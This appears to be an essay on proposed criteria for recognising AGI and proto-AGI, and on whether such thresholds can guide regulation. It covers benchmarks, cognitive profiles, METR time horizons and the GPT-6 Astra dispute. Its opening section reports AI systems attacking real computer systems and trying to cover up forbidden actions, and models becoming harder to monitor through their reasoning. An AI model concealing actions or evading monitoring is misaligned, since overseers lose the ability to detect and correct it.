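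### The shift in interpretability research

Safety researchers have changed direction too. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks, and for years it aimed to explain their mechanisms completely. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons for the change. Anthropic needs the research now, to catch misaligned behaviour in training and in use. Models have become harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried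 to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

A rival's demonstration is not among these reasons. The announcement came two weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Lindsey writes that the team's priorities had shifted over the past year, so the proof cannot have started the change. The incidents Lindsey mentions are closer to warning shots than to demonstrations. Rising capability contributed, but mainly by making the models harder to supervise.

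The shift also looks warranted given the evidence the team had. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving, and Anthropic was already using them in its monitors. But the team does not consider those tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. If the tools fail on more capable models, researchers may wish more people had continued the slower work of explaining mechanisms in full.

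Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems on which it could measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had been influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. That work showed that a practical approach could help with a safety test. It was a demonstration in the ordinary scientific sense, and it gave researchers much better evidence about what to study next than a chess victory or a famous proof would.

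Not every safety group has turned to short-term work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a theoretical programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its researchers want to estimate the chance that a model will fail catastrophically by analysing the algorithm it has learned, without waiting for a failure to appear in tests. They would then train the model to lower that estimate. The method still needs several components that nobody has built.

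Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees into safety work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and then began moving more than 100 others. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Goertzel and Pitt had expected excitement about AGI to bring more money to AGI ethics, and these transfers partly fit that prediction. But some of the new work is on security, including protecting Anthropic's models and technical secrets from theft, which the company would have good commercial reasons to do anyway.

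## Proposed criteria for recognising a proto-AGI system

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that any rule could separate a precursor of AGI from ordinary software. Researchers and companies have since proposed many rules for recognising AGI itself, most of them single tests, levels of performance, cognitive profiles, measures of learning efficiency or economic measures. These rules give different results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models of late 2026. It beats the typical person on one measure of learning efficiency but probably falls short of AGI on the best-known cognitive profile. Several of the other criteria have no published result for it.

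### Who would use a criterion

A treaty that obliged states to slow down once any of them had built a proto-AGI system would need a criterion that inspectors from rival countries could check without trusting one another. A contract needs a yes or no on a particular date, because money or rights depend on the answer, as they did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. A company writing a safety plan can tolerate false alarms if each adds only a few weeks of testing, but a missed alarm might lead it to release a dangerous model. A forecaster mostly needs a number that changes steadily enough to extrapolate, and can do without a threshold.

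Most proposals define AGI rather than its precursors, so a criterion for a precursor has to be either a partial score on the same scale or a separate milestone that a system might reach sooner. A partial score is easy to state but hard to justify. If AGI is 100%, a treaty could take effect at 70%, but a system at 70% may not differ in any important way from one at 69%.

Milestones other than AGI can be closer to what people fear. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems, and "recursive AI" could do all the work of AI research and produce much better successors without human help. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it was worried about something like cyberwarfare AI and did not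 need a definition of AGI. But a narrow program might also reach such a milestone, so reaching it would not show that AGI was near.

### Single tests

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a controlled version of the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator talked to a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A system passed if interrogators chose it about half the time or more. Over 1,023 games in total, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. According to Jones and Bergen, no system had passed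 a standard three-party test before.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, slightly more than the much more capable GPT-4o at 21%.

A treaty that used the Turing test to detect proto-AGI would probably have wrongly classified GPT-4.5 as proto-AGI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so a system could win without showing much of either. The test could also miss a more capable system that did not hide its abilities, because interrogators reached some of their most accurate verdicts by noticing that one witness did not know something any AI should know and concluding that this witness was human.

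Other proposals test ordinary achievements rather than conversation. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Goertzel suggested testing whether a robot could enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which AI would do the jobs that people are paid to do.

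None of these tests has an agreed procedure or an official record of results. The coffee test would exclude any AI without a body, even one that excelled at mathematics, and a robot that could do little besides make coffee might pass it. Nilsson's test is the most useful for recognising a precursor because it measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. A treaty could set a threshold of 20% of jobs, for example, but checking whether a system had reached it would require testing it on a great many jobs.

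In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which combines the judge from Turing's test with Nilsson's use of jobs. The judge designs several days of work that can be done on a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional would.

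The judge keeps the task secret until the test begins because, according to Ng, developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any questions they can see in advance. He also thinks it would be useful if every system failed, since that would reduce the hype about AGI and make an investment bubble less likely.

No one has published a result for an AI system on Ng's test. A pass would depend heavily on the judge's choice of job. A specialised call-centre program, for example, could pass if the judge happened to pick call-centre work. Using many judges who each choose a different job would make this less likely, and the fraction of jobs passed could then also serve as a measure of proto-AGI.

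### Levels of performance and generality

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The "Emerging" level, below these, covers systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

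The comparison group depends on the task. An AI that writes English is compared with adults who are fluent in English, and one that translates is compared with people who can translate. To rate a system, an evaluator therefore needs a broad sample of tasks and results from people skilled at each one.

The other axis has only two values, narrow and general. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaGo a Virtuoso, but a narrow one, because it could only play Go. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) repeats the requirement that a general system handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It also adds a middle column for "broad" systems that handle complex tasks in several domains. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the two-value axis too, and proposed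 five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and similar chatbots as Emerging AGI, and general systems were still at that level in about 2024. They thought Competent AGI, the next level, came closest to what many people had meant by AGI. If officials used Emerging AGI as the threshold for proto-AGI, they would wrongly include the ChatGPT of 2022, but waiting for Competent AGI would delay the alarm until many people thought AGI had already arrived. The threshold would therefore have to lie between the two levels, and the grid has no level there.

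The grid could also lead officials to overlook the system that matters most in a race. An AI that was better than every human researcher at designing AI systems, but could do nothing else, would be in the narrow column with AlphaGo. Its developer could use it to build a general system soon afterwards.

### Cognitive profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide the abilities involved into ten domains based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human ability tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

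| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

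An evaluator gives the system tasks like those in tests for people and judges whether it can do them. To test long-term storage, the evaluator might ask it to summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. Anyone can do the grading, using whatever tests are best at the time. The evaluator should also reword questions, in case the developer trained the model on the originals.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, and none came from memory storage, retrieval or speed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide the missing memory with workarounds. For example, a model can seem to remember a project because someone pasted the whole file into its prompt, but this is expensive and does not scale to weeks of accumulated experience.

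Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile as well as its total score, because the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do, but it would still qualify as proto-AGI if officials set the threshold at 90.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes a family of averages whose exponent, p, controls how much they penalise uneven profiles. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average, and smaller values of p give weak domains more weight. GPT-5 scores 57% at p = 1 and about 49% at p = 0.5. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and GPT-5's score falls to zero because it scored zero on memory storage. The penalty reflects the idea that one severe weakness can disable an otherwise capable mind, but someone still has to choose how severe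 the penalty should be.

The profile can also exclude a dangerous system. Visual and auditory processing make up 20 points, and another 8 points of working memory involve images or sounds. A text-only system could therefore score at most 72, even if it did AI research better than any human. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also leaves out autonomous action and does not specify whether answering prompts is enough.

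The latest published scores are more than a year old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's total is a poor guide to current models, which are far better at mathematics and at acting on their own.

Google DeepMind proposed a different profile in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition means knowing and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses.

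An evaluator would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a large sample of people representative of adults with at least a secondary education. For each of the ten faculties, the evaluator would report the percentage of people the system beat. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness, and one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no sample covers the full range of human ability.

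Burnell and colleagues do not add up scores across the faculties, so a strong result in mathematics cannot make up for poor memory. A treaty could count a system as proto-AGI if it beat the median in, say, eight of the ten faculties. That rule would still wrongly include a system that failed completely at learning and memory but did well at everything else.

The two profiles also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any search engine or memory module that comes with it, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a model's use of search as a workaround for unreliable recall. An AI that keeps excellent written notes might therefore do well on the DeepMind profile but score zero for memory storage on the Hendrycks profile.

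The DeepMind framework does not yet include scores for any real system. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and there are no good tests for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues were working with academics to build the missing tests.

### Learning efficiency

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that testing skills is the wrong approach, because a developer can buy skill at any task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

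intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. If they began with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. People watching a demonstration could not tell them apart, since they usually do not see the training.

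Some doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts it as a sign of intelligence but not as a full definition.

Chollet's definition led to a series of puzzle tests. The newest, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts an AI into simple turn-based games without instructions. The AI has to work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The test measures action efficiency, the number of moves an AI needs to solve a game it has never seen. To beat the test, an AI must match or exceed human efficiency on average across the private games.

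About 500 members of the public played the ARC-AGI-3 games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even on games that AI could solve.

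Astra's overall score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

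The harness had already made another model look much weaker than it was. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. A regulator who relied on the official score in July 2026 might wrongly have concluded that Sol was not a precursor.

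A specialised puzzle solver could be mistaken for a proto-AGI system. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work outside a computer. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI.

Counting moves also leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the human players received about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. An AI could therefore learn as efficiently as a person by this measure and still be too expensive to replace one.

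### Economic measures

Axios reports that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. To apply this definition fully, an evaluator would need a list of the economy's tasks, the value of each, and a comparison of AI and human performance on all of them. Nobody has published such a comparison. The closest substitutes use samples of work that people do at computers.

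Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses a benchmark of knowledge work called GDPval-AA v2, which sets human performance at 1,000 on the Elo scale used in chess. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1,818. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer its work to a person's about 99% of the time. However, the judges are AI models and may reward qualities that an employer would not.

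OpenAI's definition would exclude an AI that was brilliant at science if physical jobs made up most of the economy's value. A looser economic rule, such as a profit threshold, would include too much. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

Another economic measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model gets six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve of roughly this form:

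probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and b = 1, a model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work alone. Models usually finish much faster. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

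METR's older tasks were too easy to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. The update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

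OpenAI's internal results suggest that horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. These results put the 50% horizon at no more than about three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure.

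In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do on real research, and that the gap is growing. METR itself had warned that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. METR's number has an advantage for an outside regulator because METR does not sell the models it measures. OpenAI's number is closer to real work, but OpenAI decides which tasks to count and how long each would have taken a person.

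A rule based only on time horizons could wrongly include a coding agent that was very bad at everything else, or exclude a system with excellent judgment that was slow to learn software tools.

### The criteria applied to GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI did not yet meet the most prominent definitions, because it was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, but Astra has the best-documented ARC result. The table lists the criteria in the same order. The thresholds for a precursor are illustrative, because none of the proposals sets one.

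| Criterion | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Is it AGI? | Is it a precursor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | No published score, but GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 | Probably passes | Probably |
| Ng's work test | No published result | Unknown | Unknown |
| Morris levels | No published rating | Unknown | Yes, if Emerging is enough |
| Hendrycks profile | No published score | Probably not | Probably, if the mark is 50% |
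| DeepMind profile | No published score | Unknown | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with the other | Not according to ARC Prize | Yes, if the mark is 50% |
| OpenAI's definition | Strong on many tasks, but no comparison across the economy | Disputed | Probably |
| METR's time horizon | About a working week, according to a press report | No AGI mark exists | Yes, if the mark is one working day |

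The entry for METR is weaker than it looks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes its figure of a working week from The Information, a technology news outlet. A normal week is about 40 hours, well above the 27 hours that METR gives as the upper end for public models. The two figures may describe different tasks or success rates, and without an exact figure for Astra, nobody can say by how much it passes the mark.

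Astra does best on ARC-AGI-3 and probably worst on the Hendrycks profile, mainly because of memory. During a game, it works out the rules and improves quickly, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that this learning does not persist after the run. If Astra stores nothing between sessions, its Hendrycks score cannot exceed 90.

In August 2025 Forrester, a consulting firm, defined AGI by three abilities, which are teaching itself, collaborating and building tools. It finds that Astra builds tools well, barely meets the standard for self-learning and collaborates unreliably, but still concludes that AGI is here. Forrester calls this "competent" AGI, meaning a system that is effective in one domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues use the same word for a system that matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, which is a much higher standard.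 A contract that mentioned "competent AGI" without naming the scale could easily lead to a legal dispute.

The criteria also compare AI with different kinds of people. ARC-AGI-3 compares it with members of the public who have never seen the game, Ng's criterion with a trained professional, and Hendrycks's with a well-educated adult. Astra could beat a typical member of the public at an unfamiliar task but lose to an experienced accountant at a familiar one, so some of the criteria could give different results even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do.

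### How much warning each mark would give

If these criteria were used to recognise proto-AGI, systems would have met them at times spread over almost four years. ChatGPT reached Emerging AGI in November 2022, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in early 2025, and GPT-5 scored over 50% on the Hendrycks profile the same year. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and by May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so models probably passed one working day in between. Astra scored over 50% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness in September 2026.

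For a government that wants to act before a Sputnik moment, how quickly a benchmark score rises matters as much as the threshold it chooses. Forrester reports that leading models scored only about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before Astra. Officials watching that score would have had almost no warning, and by the time the score passed 50%, OpenAI's leaders were already describing Astra as the arrival of AGI.

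Time horizons have risen more steadily. If they double every 3.6 months, they will go from two hours to the eight-hour mark in about seven months. That might be long enough to arrange inspections, though probably not to negotiate a treaty. But METR takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and its policy is to publish the estimate once the model is public. A company could therefore pass the mark with an unreleased system, and other governments might learn of it only from the demonstration.

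## The objection that the thresholds are vague

Goertzel and Pitt's case against early regulation rests on the claim that no rule can separate narrow AI from proto-AGI clearly enough for government policy. The claim combines three complaints: the boundary is blurred, general intelligence has too many dimensions to rank systems on one line, and people disagree about what the term means. Legislators can fix a blurred boundary by choosing a number, as they already have in several AI laws. A number does less to resolve the other two problems, which are the main reasons informed people could not agree in September 2026 on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

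### Components that serve both

Goertzel and Pitt thought narrow AI and AGI were clearly different in concept, but doubted that anyone could turn the difference into a rigorous test. They asked exactly how intelligent a conversational search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. All of these improve in small steps. They found it hard to imagine the US government making Google go back to the cruder search engines of 1997 because better language processing is a step toward AGI.

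Their own project, OpenCog, had the same difficulty. Its learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and its developers had built some of them largely for that purpose. An inspector looking at one module could not have told which kind of system it would end up in. A ban on such modules would also have covered software that was useful throughout the economy and nearly always harmless.

However, finished systems can be easy to tell apart even if they share components. A tractor and a tank can use the same diesel engine, for example. The argument is therefore stronger against a ban on research, which is mostly work on components, than against rules for finished systems.

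Companies now often use the same AI system for different purposes. One large model can both answer customers' calls and prove theorems. A regulator could examine that model once instead of every product built on it, but could not judge the model by what any one product does.

### The workshops in Michigan and Tennessee

As evidence, Goertzel and Pitt cited two workshops at which experts had failed to settle on tests. Goertzel took part in both.

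The University of Michigan hosted the earlier meeting in October 2008, with money from the US Navy's research office. Laird, Wray and colleagues explain in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* that the participants wanted to explore the difficulties of evaluation and deliberately did not propose tests. One difficulty was separating a system's general ability from the knowledge its programmers had given it for a particular task. Another was that measuring generality requires measuring how diverse a set of tasks is, and nobody had a good way to do that. They recommended that researchers state explicit claims about their systems, agree on shared measures and build several common test environments that each allow many tasks.

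The second workshop met in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009 to plan a "roadmap" to human-level AGI. The resulting article, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), proposes seven scenarios, such as learning to play unfamiliar video games and attending a preschool as a robot. It recommends giving a system a few dozen related tasks in a setting that its developers could not prepare for, such as an arbitrary preschool.

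Adams and colleagues saw no obvious way to measure progress precisely, but they offered a rough scale. A system that did well in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25% of the areas of human competence, would be interesting progress. Covering 50% would be very substantial progress, and a system that covered 90% would be close to general AI.

The workshops are weaker evidence than Goertzel and Pitt suggest. The Michigan participants did not try to agree on tests, so their workshop is not an example of failing to agree. Both groups wanted to help researchers compare their work, not to find a rule that officials could apply. A measure that is too crude to guide research may still be good enough for a law. The 50% mark on the Knoxville scale could itself define proto-AGI, although someone would have to decide what counts as doing well.

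Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggested a deeper reason for the difficulty. If AGI needs ten components that work together, a system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six might hardly do anything. If a simple specialised program can also beat the unfinished AGI at any single task, every test of partial progress will favour narrow AI. A proto-AGI would then look unimpressive until it was nearly complete, and a performance threshold would miss it.

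They offered this as a hypothesis, and later systems fit it poorly. A missing component limited GPT-5 but didn't make it useless. On the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, it scored zero for storing long-term memories but got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

### Three different complaints

The blurred boundary raises the old puzzle of the heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, no single removal stops it from being a heap, yet eventually there is no heap. Similarly, an AI that can handle four-hour tasks is hardly different from one that can handle tasks of three hours and 59 minutes. This problem arises even if everyone agrees on what to measure.

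Exact measurements would not solve the problem of several dimensions. If one pupil is better at mathematics and another at languages, there may still be no single fact about which is the better pupil, even if the school knows all their marks.

People may also agree on every score and how to combine them, but mean different things by "AGI". *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2009) observed that the term had no consensus definition, although everyone believed they would recognise AGI when it appeared. In 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it counted.

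*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. Words such as "art" both describe a thing and express a judgment of its worth, so competent speakers keep disagreeing about them whatever the evidence. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, but it predicts that better evidence about what AI can do will not by itself end the dispute over the term.

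Goertzel and Pitt make all three complaints. They ask for a precise level of intelligence, which is a question about the boundary. They want a test that works across all areas of application, which raises the problem of dimensions. They also point out that AI professionals had not agreed on a border between narrow AI and AGI.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system A scores 70% in each of ten domains, while system B scores 100% in seven domains and 0% in the other three. Their ranking depends on how an evaluator combines the scores.

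| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 70% | 70% |
| Average with B's three weak domains at 15% each | 70% | 55% |
| Average with B's three weak domains at 5% each | 70% | 85% |
| Geometric mean | 70% | 0% |
| Number of domains above 60% | 10 | 7 |
| Number of domains above 80% | 0 | 7 |

A averages 70% whatever the weights, because all its scores are the same. B's average equals the total weight on its seven strong domains. If the three weak domains count for 15% each, B's average is 55%, which is below A's, but if they count for 5% each, it is 85%, which is above it.

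The last two rows use a method like the Knoxville scale, which counts the areas where a system does well. The order again depends on a choice, this time of the pass mark. An employer with a job that needs all ten abilities should prefer A. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks might be right to fear B more, if hacking needs only the seven abilities that B has.

This problem is milder for people. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* notes that someone who does well in one broad ability usually does well in others. Different weights therefore often give similar rankings. Goertzel warned in the comments on the 2011 post that AI need not follow this pattern. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that could solve such analogies had none of these.

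The same paper on averages considers what would happen if GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from zero to 30%. Its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 54%. If a treaty set its threshold at 50%, this one improvement would trigger every duty under the geometric mean but change nothing under the ordinary average.

Some comparisons do not depend on weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it ranks higher however an evaluator weights them. The choice of weights matters when two systems have different strengths, or when someone must decide whether a system has reached a threshold.

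A definition of AGI can avoid weighting tasks by requiring all of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that "all tasks at human expert level" is a coherent definition even for systems with uneven abilities. But a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to that standard or very far from it, depending on the remaining domains. People can therefore use the definition to tell when AGI has arrived, but not to recognise a precursor.

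### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's official account avoided the term. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sold the chips used to train Astra, wrote "AGI has arrived" on social media.

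Huang did not define AGI. According to Forrester, the cognitive scientist and AI industry critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved. In that conversation, AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang did not mention this standard in September. Even this standard would not have settled whether AGI had been achieved. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this would remain hypothetical until somebody saw it happen.

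Forrester, which counts Astra as AGI, accused the sceptics of raising the threshold for AGI toward superintelligence. Marcus had co-written the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. In September he pointed to ten requirements from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Roytburg's partial list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

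Forrester is right that the list is stricter, since very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. But Marcus and Brundage had agreed on the list at the end of 2024, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude Astra. Using it probably didn't change his verdict either, because Astra's weak memory would also keep it below 100% on the Hendrycks profile.

People can also have good reasons to move the goalposts. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it did not, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a test. The accusation of moving the goalposts is fairer against someone who commits to a standard and then abandons it without giving a reason once a system meets it.

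The dispute was mostly about what "AGI" means. Both sides could see Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and nobody argued that it was slightly above or below an agreed threshold. Astra's uneven abilities made the dispute harder to settle, because each side could point to real results. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI had "absolutely" not been achieved, but the test he described used an older model, GPT-5.6, which moved his playlists from one music service to another while he supervised it for three hours.

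*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had already found this pattern with evidence from 2024 and 2025. It took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several types of definition. The evidence supported the claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency. The economic evidence was insufficient. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and nobody else has repeated the work, so the result is only an illustration.

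### Clear cases

One reply to this objection is that a vague term can still have clear cases. A million grains of sand make a heap and three do not, even though nobody can say exactly how many grains a heap needs. Similarly, a spam filter is clearly not a proto-AGI system, while a system that could learn any office job in a week would clearly be at least proto-AGI. Officials could write rules for the clear cases and let inspectors judge the rest, much as courts decide what counts as "reasonable care".

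This answers much of Goertzel and Pitt's challenge about household robots. A government can leave ordinary cleaning robots alone without knowing the exact level at which one becomes dangerous. But the reply is least useful before a Sputnik moment, because a government that wants to act early has to catch systems on their way from narrow AI to AGI, and those are the borderline cases.

Clear cases also help only people who mean the same thing by the term. Huang treated Astra as a clear case of AGI, but Marcus would not accept it as one. The reply doesn't help with systems A and B either, since neither is close to a vague threshold. An evaluator could know all 20 of their scores exactly and still not know which system was closer to AGI.

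### Lines drawn by law

Lawmakers often deal with a vague boundary by setting an exact cutoff. In many countries people legally become adults on their 18th birthday, although nobody thinks they mature overnight. The cutoff excludes some capable 17-year-olds and includes some immature adults. Lawmakers accept these errors because the alternative is to assess everyone individually.

AI laws use numbers in the same way. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can estimate both figures before it finishes training a model, without having to decide whether the model is intelligent.

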